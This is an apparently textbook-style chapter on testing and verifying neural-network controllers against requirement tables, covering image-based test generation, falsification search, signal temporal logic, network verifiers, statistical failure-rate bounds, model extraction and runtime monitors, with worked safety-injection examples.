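*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) tests networks that take images as input. One requirement is that a driving network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The "if" part is the precondition, and the rest is the postcondition.

An entry in the safety injection table gives one correct output, On or Off. This postcondition allows many, since the network may brake hard, brake gently or hold its speed. The precondition also differs from a table entry because "a vehicle in the same lane" is not an input variable. The network receives a camera image of 900 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 691,200 numbers. It is extremely hard to write a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when a vehicle is ahead, since the vehicle's type and colour, the curve of the lane and the light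 all vary.

The requirement comes from a Virginia traffic law against following too closely, and Mozumder and colleagues deliberately made it weaker than the law. Its ten-metre threshold is shorter than the smallest gap under the state's safe-distance rule, and it does not require braking. Every violation of the requirement therefore breaks the law, but a network can break the law without violating it. At 100 km/h, for example, a two-second gap is about 56 metres, so a car following at 15 metres is much too close, but the requirement does not apply to it.

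A single requirement for the safety injection system has the same weakness. A controller that always injects satisfies the earlier requirement that injection be on whenever the pressure is below 900 and Reset is On, but it violates the complete tables at a pressure of 920.

The driving network has seven requirements:

| Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is ahead in the same lane, within 10 metres | Do not accelerate |
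| A red or yellow light controls the car's lane | Decelerate |
| A green light controls the car's lane, and no vehicle is ahead in the lane within 10 metres | Accelerate |
| The car is in the rightmost lane and not in an intersection | Do not steer right |
| The car is in the leftmost lane and not in an intersection | Do not steer left |
| A vehicle is in the lane to the left, within 7 metres | Do not steer left |
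| A vehicle is in the lane to the right, within 7 metres | Do not steer right |

This list would fail both checks that SCR tables have to pass. It fails disjointness because several preconditions can hold at once. For example, three hold when a car is at a red light in the rightmost lane with another car 5 metres ahead, and slowing down in a straight line satisfies all three requirements. It fails coverage because a car in the middle lane of an empty road with no traffic light meets none of the preconditions, so any output passes. The green-light requirement applies only when no vehicle is within 10 metres, so it never requires acceleration where the first requirement forbids it.

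### Generating test images from a precondition

RBT4DNN produces images that should satisfy a precondition and checks the network's output against the postcondition:

1. Label each training image with the terms from the requirements that apply to it, such as "within 10 metres".
2. Select the images whose labels satisfy the precondition.
3. Use them to adapt a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image matching a text description. The text for all of these images is the precondition.
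4. Give the adapted model the precondition as its prompt and generate test images.
5. Run the network on each image and check the postcondition, for example that the acceleration is zero or less.

The labelling is automatic. For driving scenes, a program follows a graph of the vehicles and lanes and the distances between them. For faces and animals, another model answers yes-or-no questions about each image. Step 3 is necessary because the unadapted diffusion model produced scenes unlike the training images, with oncoming cars and a different camera angle. Adapting it took about 50 to 80 minutes per requirement on one graphics processor.

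Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four datasets:

| Images | Requirements | Example | Network under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6 | A very thick 7 is still a 7 | Classifier, 99.5% accurate |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 6 | A person with eyeglasses and a hat is wearing eyeglasses | Classifier, 90.3% accurate |
| Simulated driving (SGSM) | 7 | See the table above | Predicts steering and acceleration |
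| Photographs (ImageNet) | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs is some kind of bird | Three classifiers, 85.4% to 87.1% accurate |

A model checker's counterexample always makes its branch predicate true, but a generated image may not show what its prompt describes. To measure how often images matched their prompts, Mozumder and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each term and counted an image as a match if the classifiers' outputs made the precondition true. For the 19 requirements on the first three datasets, 91.9 percent of the images matched.

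That figure is only approximate, because the classifiers also make mistakes. They found a match for only 85.2 percent of real faces whose labels satisfied the preconditions, compared with 95.2 percent of the generated faces. Some of the labels were wrong too. Of ten real images that the classifiers rejected for "eyeglasses and wavy hair", one showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair.

### Real failures and false alarms

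Mozumder and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of the 19 requirements and repeated this ten times. For 17 requirements, the network failed on at least some images. A failure is a false alarm if the image does not satisfy the precondition, so the researchers inspected 30 failing images for each of the ten cases in which fewer than 90 percent of tests passed.

The reported false positive rates, all below 11.5 percent, are shares of all tests rather than of failures. For the green-light requirement, the estimated rate was 11.3 percent, and false positives apparently accounted for every failure, because all 30 inspected images showed a vehicle within 10 metres. The researchers then removed scenes with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the diffusion model's training images. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and it was also a false positive. The requirement is one of the 17 with failures,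 although the inspections found no real fault in the network.

The network often violated the red-light requirement by not slowing down, but in the failing images that the researchers examined, the red light was far down the road. These failures suggest a problem with the requirement, and an engineer could respond by adding a maximum distance to the precondition.

The three ImageNet classifiers passed between 93.7 and 99.5 percent of their tests. These rates are higher than the classifiers' normal accuracy because the postconditions are weak. ImageNet has 59 labels for birds, and any of them satisfies the bird requirement, so a classifier that labels a hen as a pelican passes. When all three classifiers failed on an image of an insect, the most common wrong labels were flowers, and one such image showed a moth sitting on a daisy.

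### How preconditions differ from branch predicates

A precondition selects a case of the required behaviour, as a branch predicate does, but a tester can't use the two in the same way:

| | Branch predicate | Precondition in RBT4DNN |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to | Variables with known values | Features of an image |
| Source of the test | A model checker finds inputs that make it true | A diffusion model generates an image that probably makes it true |
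| Number true at once | Exactly one per table | None, one or several |
| Time | Can compare the old and new states | A single image |
| Tests | One is enough for coverage | 1,000 images per requirement |

Generating many images makes sense because a correct result on one image is weak evidence about the rest. If a network is right on 97 percent of the images that satisfy a precondition, a single test has a 3 percent chance of exposing the fault. With 100 independent tests, the chance is about 95 percent.

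More images do not help if none comes from the region where the network is wrong. RBT4DNN adapts its diffusion model using the tested network's training data, so a situation missing from that data is likely to be rare in the tests too. If the four-neuron network's training data had a gap from 908 to 911, where the network is wrong, a generator trained on the same data would probably produce few pressures there, and the fault could remain undetected after many tests.

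Each test is a single image, so RBT4DNN also can't check whether a controller retains state, such as a block on injection. Mozumder and colleagues leave to future work a measure of how thoroughly a suite covers a precondition when no test fails.

### Searching for a violation

A tester can search for a failing test instead of sampling from a precondition. Formica and colleagues do this with Simulink's Requirements Tables. Their tool translates a table into a fitness function, which is positive if a run satisfies the table and negative if it violates it. A value close to zero means the run narrowly satisfied or violated the table. A search algorithm then varies the inputs to push the value below zero.

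| Part of the table | Value |
|---|---|
| a > b or a ≥ b | a − b |
| a < b or a ≤ b | b − a |
| not e | −e |
| e₁ and e₂ | the smaller of the two values |
| e₁ or e₂ | the larger of the two values |
| pre ⇒ post | the larger of −pre and post |
| the whole table | the smallest value of any row at any time |

For the steam condenser's range of 87 to 87.5, a pressure of 87.321 has margins of 0.321 and 0.179, so the value is 0.179.

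The tool simplifies the rule for preconditions by giving a row an infinite value while its precondition is false, so the search cannot measure how close the precondition is to becoming true. A row about the mode High would not influence the search until a test happened to reach High. A model checker with a trap property searches from the start for a way to reach that case.

The same idea can find the fault in the four-neuron network if the tester can read its score. The network should leave TooLow at pressures from 900 to 999, and it leaves if its score is positive, so the score can serve as the fitness value. Suppose a search always moves to the neighbouring pressure with the lowest score. From 920, where the score is 20.5, it moves down to 911, where the score is −0.5, and finds the fault. From 902, it moves down to 900, where the score is 0.5, and gets stuck. Of the 100 starting pressures,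 95 lead to the fault, whereas a single random test has a 4 percent chance of exposing it. If the tester sees only the decision to stay or leave, the fitness value has just two levels and can't guide the search.

Formica and colleagues tried their tool on models of an automatic transmission and a cruise controller, and on a small tutorial example from MathWorks. They varied the models and the thresholds in the tables to get 60 combinations, and ran the search ten times on each. The search used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a local optimum. They repeated the experiment with random inputs.

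| Model | Combinations | Failing test found by annealing | Average iterations to a failure, annealing | Average iterations to a failure, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 24 | 23 | 73.4 | 25.9 |
| Cruise controller | 24 | 21 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Tutorial example | 12 | 7 | 24.1 | 39.0 |

Annealing found a failing test for 51 of the 60 combinations, or 85 percent. Because the researchers altered the models and thresholds, this figure measures how well the search finds failures, not how often such systems have faults. Three of the failures were in versions of the cruise controller where an earlier tool had found none, and tests on an industrial driving simulator confirmed them.

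A violation may exist even when the search finds none. Formica and colleagues explain why no violation is possible for five of the nine remaining combinations. They thought violations were probably impossible for three more, all with the cruise controller, but random inputs produced a violation in one run out of ten. For the last combination, a version of the transmission, random inputs produced a violation in all ten runs, while annealing got stuck every time.

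Random inputs did well because many failures were easy to find. For instance, the transmission often failed when the throttle was above 90 percent. For one combination, the researchers restricted the throttle and brake to make failures rarer. Annealing still found a failure in all ten runs, after an average of 147.5 iterations, while random inputs found one in only five runs, after an average of 402.8.

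None of the three models appears to contain a learned component. Formica and colleagues took the transmission model from a competition that also has a neural-network benchmark. They left out that benchmark because its requirements nest several temporal operators, which a Requirements Table can express only with additional signals. But their search only runs a model and reads its outputs, so a tester could apply it unchanged to a neural network.

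### Signal temporal logic and its robustness value

The fitness function builds on earlier work with signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on quantities that vary over time. STL attaches time limits to the operators of temporal logic:

- □[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
- ♢[a,b] φ: φ holds at some moment from a to b seconds from now.

The robustness value of a formula measures how far a run is from violating or satisfying the formula. It follows the rules in the fitness table, and also takes the smallest value over the interval for □ and the largest for ♢.

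As an example, suppose that the reactor's pressure p should recover quickly after a drop:

□[0,2] ♢[0,3] (p ≥ 900)

At seconds 0, 1 and 2, the pressure must be at least 900 either immediately or within the next three seconds. With one reading per second, a run could look like this:

| Second | Pressure | p − 900 | Largest value over this and the next three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 920 | 20 | 20 |
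| 1 | 890 | −10 | 4 |
| 2 | 880 | −20 | 10 |
| 3 | 895 | −5 | |
| 4 | 904 | 4 | |
| 5 | 910 | 10 | |

The smallest number in the last column is 4, so the run satisfies the requirement with a robustness of 4. The run would still satisfy it if every reading were 4 lower. If the pressure at second 4 were 897 instead of 904, the robustness would be −3, and the run would violate the requirement.

Formica and colleagues point out that an atomic STL statement refers to a single moment. It therefore can't compare a signal with its previous value, as a row of a Requirements Table can. Events such as @T(mWaterPres ≥ Low) require this comparison.

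### Training on counterexamples

Dang, Donzé and colleagues (2024), in *Counter-Example Guided Imitation Learning of Feedback Controllers from Temporal Logic Specifications*, use STL to improve a network during training. The network imitates an existing controller that, at every step, calculates the best thrust for a simulated flying robot over a fixed period ahead. A network can compute similar commands faster and on cheaper hardware.

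Imitation learning suffers from compounding error. The training examples come from runs of the existing controller. If the network makes a small mistake, the robot drifts into states that are rare in those runs, where the network is likely to make a larger mistake. Dang and colleagues address this by adding examples from the states where the network fails:

1. Choose starting states spread evenly over a grid, run the existing controller from each, and train the network on the results. Keep only one example per grid cell.
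2. Run the network in the simulation and search for a run that violates the STL requirement.
3. If the search finds one, pick states from that run in cells without training data, preferably close to cells that have some.
4. Run the existing controller from those states, add the new examples and retrain the network.
5. Repeat until the search finds no violation, the violations reach no new cells, or the number of rounds hits a limit.

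They also measure coverage as the share of cells in a finer grid that the training runs and the search have visited. Branches come from the requirement, but these cells come from the ranges of the state variables, so they can separate states that a table treats alike. The drawback is that the grid can have too many cells to cover easily. The robot's state has six variables, so ten intervals for each give a million cells.

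A coarse grid can also end the process too early. Suppose engineers trained the four-neuron network this way, using cells 20 units wide, and the cell from 900 to 919 already had an example at 905. If the search found the wrong decision at 910, the procedure would discard that state because its cell already had an example. It would then report that the counterexamples add no new data and stop, leaving a known fault in the network. Dang and colleagues say the grid is probably too coarse in that case.

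For the robot, they summarised position, direction and speed as a single distance from the target state. This distance must never exceed 15, and within 14 seconds it must fall below 2 and stay there. They ran six rounds in about two hours. To compare the network with the original controller, they estimated the range of limits each fails to meet and divided the size of the network's range by the original's. The ratio was 2.12 after the first round, 1.52 after the second and 1.25 after the fifth. The network still couldn't hold the robot as close to the target as the original could.

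Dang and colleagues do not require the network to copy the original exactly, because it may meet the requirement in another way, perhaps with a smaller overshoot. An SCR oracle does not allow such differences. If the search finds no violation, Dang and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that the network is correct, but it is not a proof.

### Feedback from the plant

Test sequences from SCR tables fix all inputs in advance. In operation, however, a controller's output affects its later inputs, because coolant injection changes the pressure. Suppose the pressure rises by 20 per second with injection on and falls by 10 with it off. Starting in TooLow at 880 with no block, a correct controller and one that uses the four-neuron network to leave TooLow produce different histories:

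| Second | Pressure, correct controller | Injection | Pressure, four-neuron network | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | On | 880 | On |
| 1 | 900 | Off | 900 | Off |
| 2 | 890 | On | 890 | On |
| 3 | 910 | Off | 910 | On (wrong) |
| 4 | 900 | Off | 930 | Off |
| 5 | 890 | On | 920 | Off |

If a tester replays the pressures from the correct controller, the test correctly fails at second 3. But at second 4 the network receives a reading of 900, although its own output would have raised the pressure to 930. From then on, the test uses a situation that could not arise with this controller in this plant.

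With complete SCR tables, this does not affect the verdict. The first wrong output already fails the test, and a controller that makes no mistakes produces the same history as the tables. Partial requirements are harder to test this way, because two acceptable controllers can produce different histories. Suppose the requirements allow a controller either to brake or to hold its speed when its car is 9 metres behind another. The camera images a second later depend on which it does, so a recorded series of images can match only one of these choices.

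Mozumder et al. avoid the problem by testing one image at a time, but their tests can't show whether a wrong decision would lead to a collision. Formica et al. and Dang et al. instead run the controller together with a simulated plant. The tester then chooses only what lies outside the feedback loop, such as the slope of the road or the robot's starting state.

The results of such tests depend on the simulation. Formica and colleagues had to rebuild the cruise controller's vehicle model on a new computer. In their tests, the car sometimes failed to reach the desired speed in time, but it never violated the limits on acceleration and jerk, although it had in the original study. They suggest that small differences between the vehicle models, for example in mass, may explain the different results. Zhang and Li found that none of the 83 papers in their review focused on precisely defining the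 test configuration.

### Choosing inputs during the test

Another way to deal with unpredictable outputs is to choose each input only after seeing how the system responded to the previous one. Sankur, Jéron and colleagues develop this approach for factory controllers in *Online Test Synthesis From Requirements*. They write the requirements as an automaton, a state machine that follows the inputs and outputs and enters an error state when the system violates a requirement. The goal of the test is to bring the automaton into a chosen state.

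In the paper's example, a carriage must move forward when it is at the back of its track with cargo on board, and stop at the front. It reaches the goal state when it has delivered the cargo. If the controller does not move the carriage, the automaton enters its error state and the tester reports a violation.

A simple online tester picks random inputs from those that could still lead to the goal, and resets the system when the goal has become unreachable. If the system can reach the goal and each attempt may be long enough, the tester eventually succeeds with probability 1, but this can take a very long time. With two on-off inputs, the probability of picking one particular series of ten steps is about one in a million.

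To speed this up, Sankur and colleagues treat the test as a game between the tester and the system. The tester prefers inputs that lead to the goal whatever the system does. If none exist, it steers towards a state where at least one possible output would bring the goal closer. They combine this strategy with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out series of inputs and returns more often to the promising ones. In a small case study, the combination reached a goal that neither method reached alone.

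Sankur and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a form of reinforcement learning, to choose tests for an unknown program. They assume that the program is deterministic, has finitely many states and can be reset. A network with fixed weights running on a computer can meet these conditions.

Inputs in online testing can still be unrealistic, because the tester may set any sensor reading that the automaton does not exclude. The goals also come from the requirements, not from the network's memory. For example, an automaton for the safety injection tables needs only one state for low pressure with a block in force, and a test reaches that state as soon as the operator turns Block on. If the network loses a block on the 69th step, the test misses the fault unless a later part of it happens to hold the block for 69 steps.

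None of the four groups, including Sankur and colleagues, ran a branch-coverage suite derived from SCR tables on a neural network or tested a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Mozumder and colleagues describe requirements-based testing of neural networks as "largely unexplored". Such a trial on the safety injection system would need no image generator, because the inputs are a pressure and two switches. A tester could feed a recurrent network the seven input changes that reach all 12 branches and compare its outputs with those the tables specify.

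## Guarantees for each branch of a learned controller

A network that passed the seven input changes would have given the right output at least once in every branch. The branch list can support stronger claims, because each predicate describes a whole region of inputs and the table gives the output required there. For example, the four-neuron network must leave TooLow at every pressure from 900 to 999, but it stays in TooLow from 908 to 911. An engineer can try to prove that a network is right throughout such a region, estimate how often it is wrong, study a simpler model of it, or check its outputs while it runs.

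### Proving a branch

A network verifier is a program that takes a network, a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. It tries to prove that every input that meets the precondition gives an output that meets the postcondition. A branch supplies both. For leaving TooLow, with s(p) for the network's score at pressure p, they are:

- Precondition: 900 ≤ p ≤ 999
- Postcondition: s(p) > 0

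The verifier searches for a pressure in this range with a score of zero or less. If it finds one, it returns that pressure as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the branch. A model checker does the same with a trap property, though the tester then wants a counterexample rather than a proof.

Most verifiers start with rough bounds and refine them. The corrected network, whose score is A − 2B + 4C − 2D − 899.5, shows the steps:

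1. Bound each neuron separately. Between 900 and 999, A is at least 900, B is at most 94, C is at least 0 and D is at most 84. The score is therefore at least 900 − 188 + 0 − 168 − 899.5 = −355.5. This proves nothing, because B and D cannot be at their highest while A and C are at their lowest.
2. Bound each neuron by straight lines that depend on the pressure. For example, B is never above (94/99)(p − 900), and C is never below 0.65(p − 910). With lines like these, the score is at least about −25.5.
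3. Split the range at the neurons' borders, 905, 910 and 915. Between borders the score is linear, so its lowest value is at one end.

| Pressure | 900 | 905 | 910 | 915 | 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, corrected network | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 99.5 |
| Score, faulty network | 0.5 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 15.5 | 99.5 |

The corrected network's score never falls below 0.5, which proves that the network meets this branch's requirement. The faulty network's lowest score is −4.5, at a pressure of 910, which is a counterexample. Six tests covering every activation region missed this fault, but the verifier cannot miss it because it accounts for every pressure in the range.

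Splitting also makes verification slow, because each neuron that may be on or off can double the number of parts. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Verifiers treat the pressure as a real number, so when an engineer translates the table for a verifier, the region for staying in TooLow should end at 899. If the engineer wrote "below 900", the verifier could return 899.7 as a counterexample because the network leaves TooLow there, even though the sensor never gives that reading. A verifier might also set a switch to 0.4, so the engineer should run a separate task for each setting of the switches.

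### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Each task consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned straight-line bounds with splitting and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track.

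Many tasks involve checking whether a classifier gives the same answer for all images very close to a given one. The first two sets of tasks below are more like requirement branches, because at least some of their preconditions are ranges that engineers chose for a reason.

| Tasks | Networks | Settled by the best tools |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advisories for aircraft on a collision course (ACAS Xu) | 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and 5 inputs | All 186: 139 proved, 47 refuted |
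| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 3 networks with 400 to 800 inputs | All 62: 45 proved, 17 refuted |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust, with tasks chosen by how long verification took | 6 networks | 38 of 60: 27 proved, 11 refuted |

When researchers first attempted the ACAS Xu tasks, some took days and some did not finish. Three tools now settle all of them within 116 seconds each. The aerospace company Collins proposed the second set, which includes requirements of the same form as a row of a requirement table: "if the inputs are in these ranges, the predicted life must be in that range".

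A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it, because proofs are hard to check independently. Counterexamples are much easier, since anyone can run the network on them. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, while an unfinished tool had 955, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that others can check. Until then, an engineer can run two independent verifiers on the same branch.

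Rounding causes another gap, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic. An engineer can allow for this by requiring a margin, such as s(p) ≥ 0.01, which the corrected network easily meets.

### Networks with memory

The proof above covers a single evaluation of a network. To cover several steps of a recurrent network, an engineer can make one copy of the network per step and pass each copy's internal state to the next, which produces a larger feedforward network. For the network that multiplies a stored block by 0.99 at every step, a proof over 68 steps would succeed, and an attempt over 69 steps would find the step where the block is lost.

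No fixed number of copies covers histories of every length. For that, the engineer needs an invariant, a set of internal states with three properties:

- It contains the starting state.
- No permitted input leads out of it.
- The network's output is right in every state in it.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work on inferring invariants for recurrent networks, but *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that current methods cannot effectively verify recurrent controllers trained by reinforcement learning, partly because the sets of reachable states become unmanageable as histories get longer. Several of the tools accept recurrent networks, but none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses one.

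Researchers have had some success with a different property, stability, which roughly means that the plant returns to its target state after a disturbance. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) extends a method for proving stability to recurrent networks. But a stable controller can still give a wrong output in one branch of a table.

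Designers can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the memory outside the network. VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend, consists of nine small feedforward networks, one for each advisory the system could have issued a second earlier. Ordinary code stores the last advisory and uses it to select the next network. A safety injection controller could likewise store the mode and tOverridden in ordinary variables and use one network per mode. Each branch would then concern a single evaluation of one network, which a verifier can handle.

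### Feedback and requirements over time

A controller may be wrong only on inputs that never occur in its plant. To prove this, a tool has to analyse the controller together with a model of the plant. It computes a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, then after two steps, and so on.

Take the earlier plant, in which the pressure rises by 20 per second with injection on and falls by 10 with it off. If the faulty network starts in TooLow at any pressure from 882 to 887, with no block in force, the sets are:

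| Second | Pressure | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 882 to 887 | On |
| 1 | 902 to 907 | Off |
| 2 | 892 to 897 | On |
| 3 | 912 to 917 | Off |
| 4 | 902 to 907 | Off |

The last row repeats the row for second 1, so the system cycles through these ranges forever and never reaches 908 to 911. The network makes no mistake from these starting pressures, even though a verifier that checks the network alone would refute the branch. The proof depends on the plant model being exact, because if the pressure could rise by 21 in a second, it could go from 887 straight to 908.

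Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 systems of this kind. In the VerticalCAS task, the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below another aircraft at each of the next ten steps. Two of the tools analysed two fixed ways in which the pilot might respond, with the same results:

| Initial climb rate, feet per second | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer |
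|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| −22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| −25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The three proofs are weaker than the full requirement, which covers every acceleration the pilot might choose. The violations are conclusive, because one bad run is enough to show that the controller fails the requirement.

The controllers in this comparison have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, making them far smaller than some networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. One difficulty is that the computed sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at every step. On a spacecraft docking task, simulations looked safe, but the sets grew so much that no tool could prove the requirement for all the starting states. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability the central obstacle.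 Dang and colleagues also say that, in practice, formal methods can handle only problems of very limited size and complexity.

### Estimating the failure rate of a branch

If proof is out of reach, a tester can run many tests in the same branch and draw a statistical conclusion. Let q be the branch's failure rate, the probability that the network is wrong on an input drawn at random from the branch. The probability that n independent tests all pass is

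(1 − q)ⁿ

After n passes, the tester can rule out every q for which this probability is below 5 percent. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 passes shows, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, and a run of 3,000 shows that it is below 0.1 percent. The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of passes that long would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

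The faulty network is wrong at four of the 100 whole-number pressures from 900 to 999. If a tester draws pressures uniformly, 73 tests have slightly less than a 95 percent chance of including a failure, because 0.96⁷³ is about 0.051. With 74 tests, the chance is just over 95 percent. (If the tester never repeats a pressure, 52 tests are enough, and 100 tests would settle the question completely. Random sampling is more useful when a branch has too many inputs to try them all.)

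A failure rate always refers to a particular distribution of inputs. The same network has very different rates depending on how the pressure behaves when it rises out of the TooLow range:

| Behaviour of the pressure | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Every pressure from 900 to 999 is equally likely | 4% |
| It rises by at most 10 per step, and all 55 possible steps are equally likely | 5.5% |
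| It rises by at most 5 per step | 0% |
| A pump always restores it to exactly 910 | 100% |

A tester who simulated the third plant could run a million tests without a failure and still have no useful bound on the failure rate in the fourth. If no input is more than k times as likely in operation as in the tests, the failure rate in operation is at most k times the bound from the tests. For example, a bound of 1 percent from uniform tests becomes 10 percent if the plant uses only ten of the 100 pressures, all equally often.

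Choosing the distribution is harder for controllers with memory, because each test is a whole history that starts from a reset, and the tester must also decide how long the histories should be.

### Why each branch needs its own bound

Testers often draw inputs from normal operation without regard to branches. Suppose they run 3,000 such tests without a failure and so bound the overall failure rate at 0.1 percent. If one branch accounts for only one input in 1,000, the network could be wrong on every input in that branch without exceeding the bound. The tests also have about a 5 percent chance of missing the branch entirely. In the safety injection system, low pressure with a block in force could be this rare if operators use the block only during start-up.

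If a branch makes up a share w of all inputs, a bound of ε on the overall failure rate implies only that the branch's own failure rate is below ε/w. To show that a branch with w = 0.001 fails less than 0.1 percent of the time, a tester would need about three million tests drawn from normal operation, but only 3,000 drawn from that branch alone.

With 12 branches, this requires 36,000 tests. Each of the 12 bounds has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be much higher. To have 95 percent confidence in all 12, the tester can allow each bound a 5/12 percent chance of being wrong, which raises the number of tests to about 5,500 per branch.

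These calculations do not apply to tests that a search algorithm chose. SobolBox, one of the tools in the competition, spreads points evenly over the input region and then searches near the highest and lowest outputs. It found 42 of the 47 counterexamples in the ACAS Xu tasks, so it is a good way to look for faults. However, its developer warns that its report that a requirement holds is not a proof. The report also gives no failure rate, because the points are not independent draws from a known distribution.

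### Extracting a simpler model

Another approach is to build a model of the network that has branches of its own. For a network without memory, this can be a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of questions such as "is the pressure at least 900?" An engineer can extract one as follows:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record its decisions.
2. Fit a tree to the results by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates the decisions.
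3. Compare each leaf of the tree, the region where a series of questions ends, with the requirement table.
4. Run the tree and the network on new inputs and count how often they disagree.

For the faulty network on pressures from 0 to 999, a tree with the single question "at least 900?" agrees with the network at 996 of 1,000 pressures. The tree matches the requirement exactly, so it passes any test. The four disagreements are the network's four faults, which simplifying the network into this tree has removed.

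A tree with thresholds at 900, 908 and 912 agrees with the network everywhere. One of its leaves is "stay in TooLow from 908 to 911", which contradicts the table. A tester who covers the tree's leaves as well as the table's branches would have to run a test there, and it would fail. But the tree can have this leaf only if the inputs in step 1 included at least one of those four pressures. With 100 random pressures from 0 to 999, there is about a 67 percent chance that none of the four was included.

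The remaining disagreement sets a limit on what the tree can show about the network:

failure rate of the network ≤ failure rate of the tree + rate of disagreement

Even if the tree is perfect, the tester still has to bound how often the network disagrees with it. Sampling gives the same 3/n bound as testing the network directly, so the tree helps locate faults but doesn't strengthen the guarantee. Engineers could also run the tree instead of the network. They could then read and test the controller's cases one by one, but they would lose whatever the network did better.

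A verifier can replace the sampled rate with a proven limit. One set of tasks in the competition does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. In each region, the verifier must prove that the network's output is within a fixed margin of a linear model. For the faulty network, the natural linear model is p − 899.5, and the true score is never above it and at most 15 below it. These bounds guarantee that the network stays at pressures of 899 or below and leaves at pressures of 915 or above. Only pressures from 900 to 914 need further checks.

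For a recurrent network, the corresponding model is a finite automaton. The usual method divides the network's internal states into cells and treats each cell as one state of the automaton. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of memory values. For example, dividing each of ten values into ten intervals makes ten billion cells. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives this growth as the reason the method works only for small networks.

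Coarse cells can also hide faults. Suppose an engineer divides the decaying block value at 0.5 into "blocked" and "not blocked" and learns the transitions from short runs. In the resulting automaton, a block lasts until Reset turns on or the pressure reaches High, as the table requires. But the network loses the block after 68 steps, and an automaton that reproduced this would need about 70 states. A complete test suite could compare the automaton with the network, but only by assuming a limit on the network's number of states.

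### Checking the conditions while the controller runs

The table's conditions can also serve as a check in operation. A monitor is a small program that reads the same measurements as the network, evaluates the conditions at each step and replaces an output that violates them. For the requirement that injection be on whenever pressure is low and Reset is On, the monitor needs two lines:

```
if pressure < 900 and reset == On:
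    injection = On
```

The monitor works for any network, including large and recurrent ones, because it checks only inputs and outputs. It also works for a network that keeps learning in operation, which Zhang and Li say must be verified at run time. A programmer writes the monitor from the requirements, so its structure follows the table's cases, and the usual argument for one test per branch applies again.

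A monitor for a complete set of SCR tables could replace the network, so monitors are more useful with partial requirements, which rule out dangerous outputs and leave the rest to the network. They still have several limits:

- The system must be able to measure the conditions. To check that a car does not accelerate within 10 metres of another, the monitor needs a reliable distance sensor. If a second network estimates the distance from camera images, engineers have to test that network as well.
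- There must be a safe output to switch to. Turning injection on at low pressure is such an output, but braking hard may not be if another car is close behind.
- A violation of a time limit may become certain only when it is too late to prevent. If the pressure must recover within three seconds and does not, the monitor can report this only at the end of the third second.
- A faulty sensor can mislead the network and the monitor together. Zhang and Li found no study among the 83 in their review that focused on such common causes of failure.

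A monitor also gives no information about the network before deployment. If the network is often wrong, the monitor's simple rule controls the plant much of the time, so engineers still need tests or proofs to estimate how often the monitor will intervene.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What it assumes | What it establishes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The verifier is correct, rounding does not change decisions and, with feedback, the plant model is accurate | The output is right for every input in the branch | From under a second to hours of computing, with no answer for some large networks and most recurrent ones |
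| Sampling | Tests are independent and follow the distribution of inputs in operation | The branch's failure rate is below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence | About 3,000 tests per branch for a bound of 0.1 percent, each with a known correct result |
| Extraction | The sampled inputs reveal the network's own cases | The network's failure rate is at most the model's plus their rate of disagreement | Sampling, fitting and a separate check of the disagreement, with exponential growth for networks with memory |
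| Run-time checking | The system can measure the conditions, the monitor is correct and a safe output exists | Every output that reaches the plant meets the checked conditions | A monitor and possibly extra sensors in every installed system, and a loss of performance whenever the monitor intervenes |

Engineers can choose a different method for each branch. They might prove the branches that depend only on pressure and sample those that depend on how long a block has lasted. If a proof attempt or a test reveals a fault, they will probably retrain the network and then have to repeat the proofs, sampling and extraction for the new weights. The monitor can stay the same because it depends only on the requirements.
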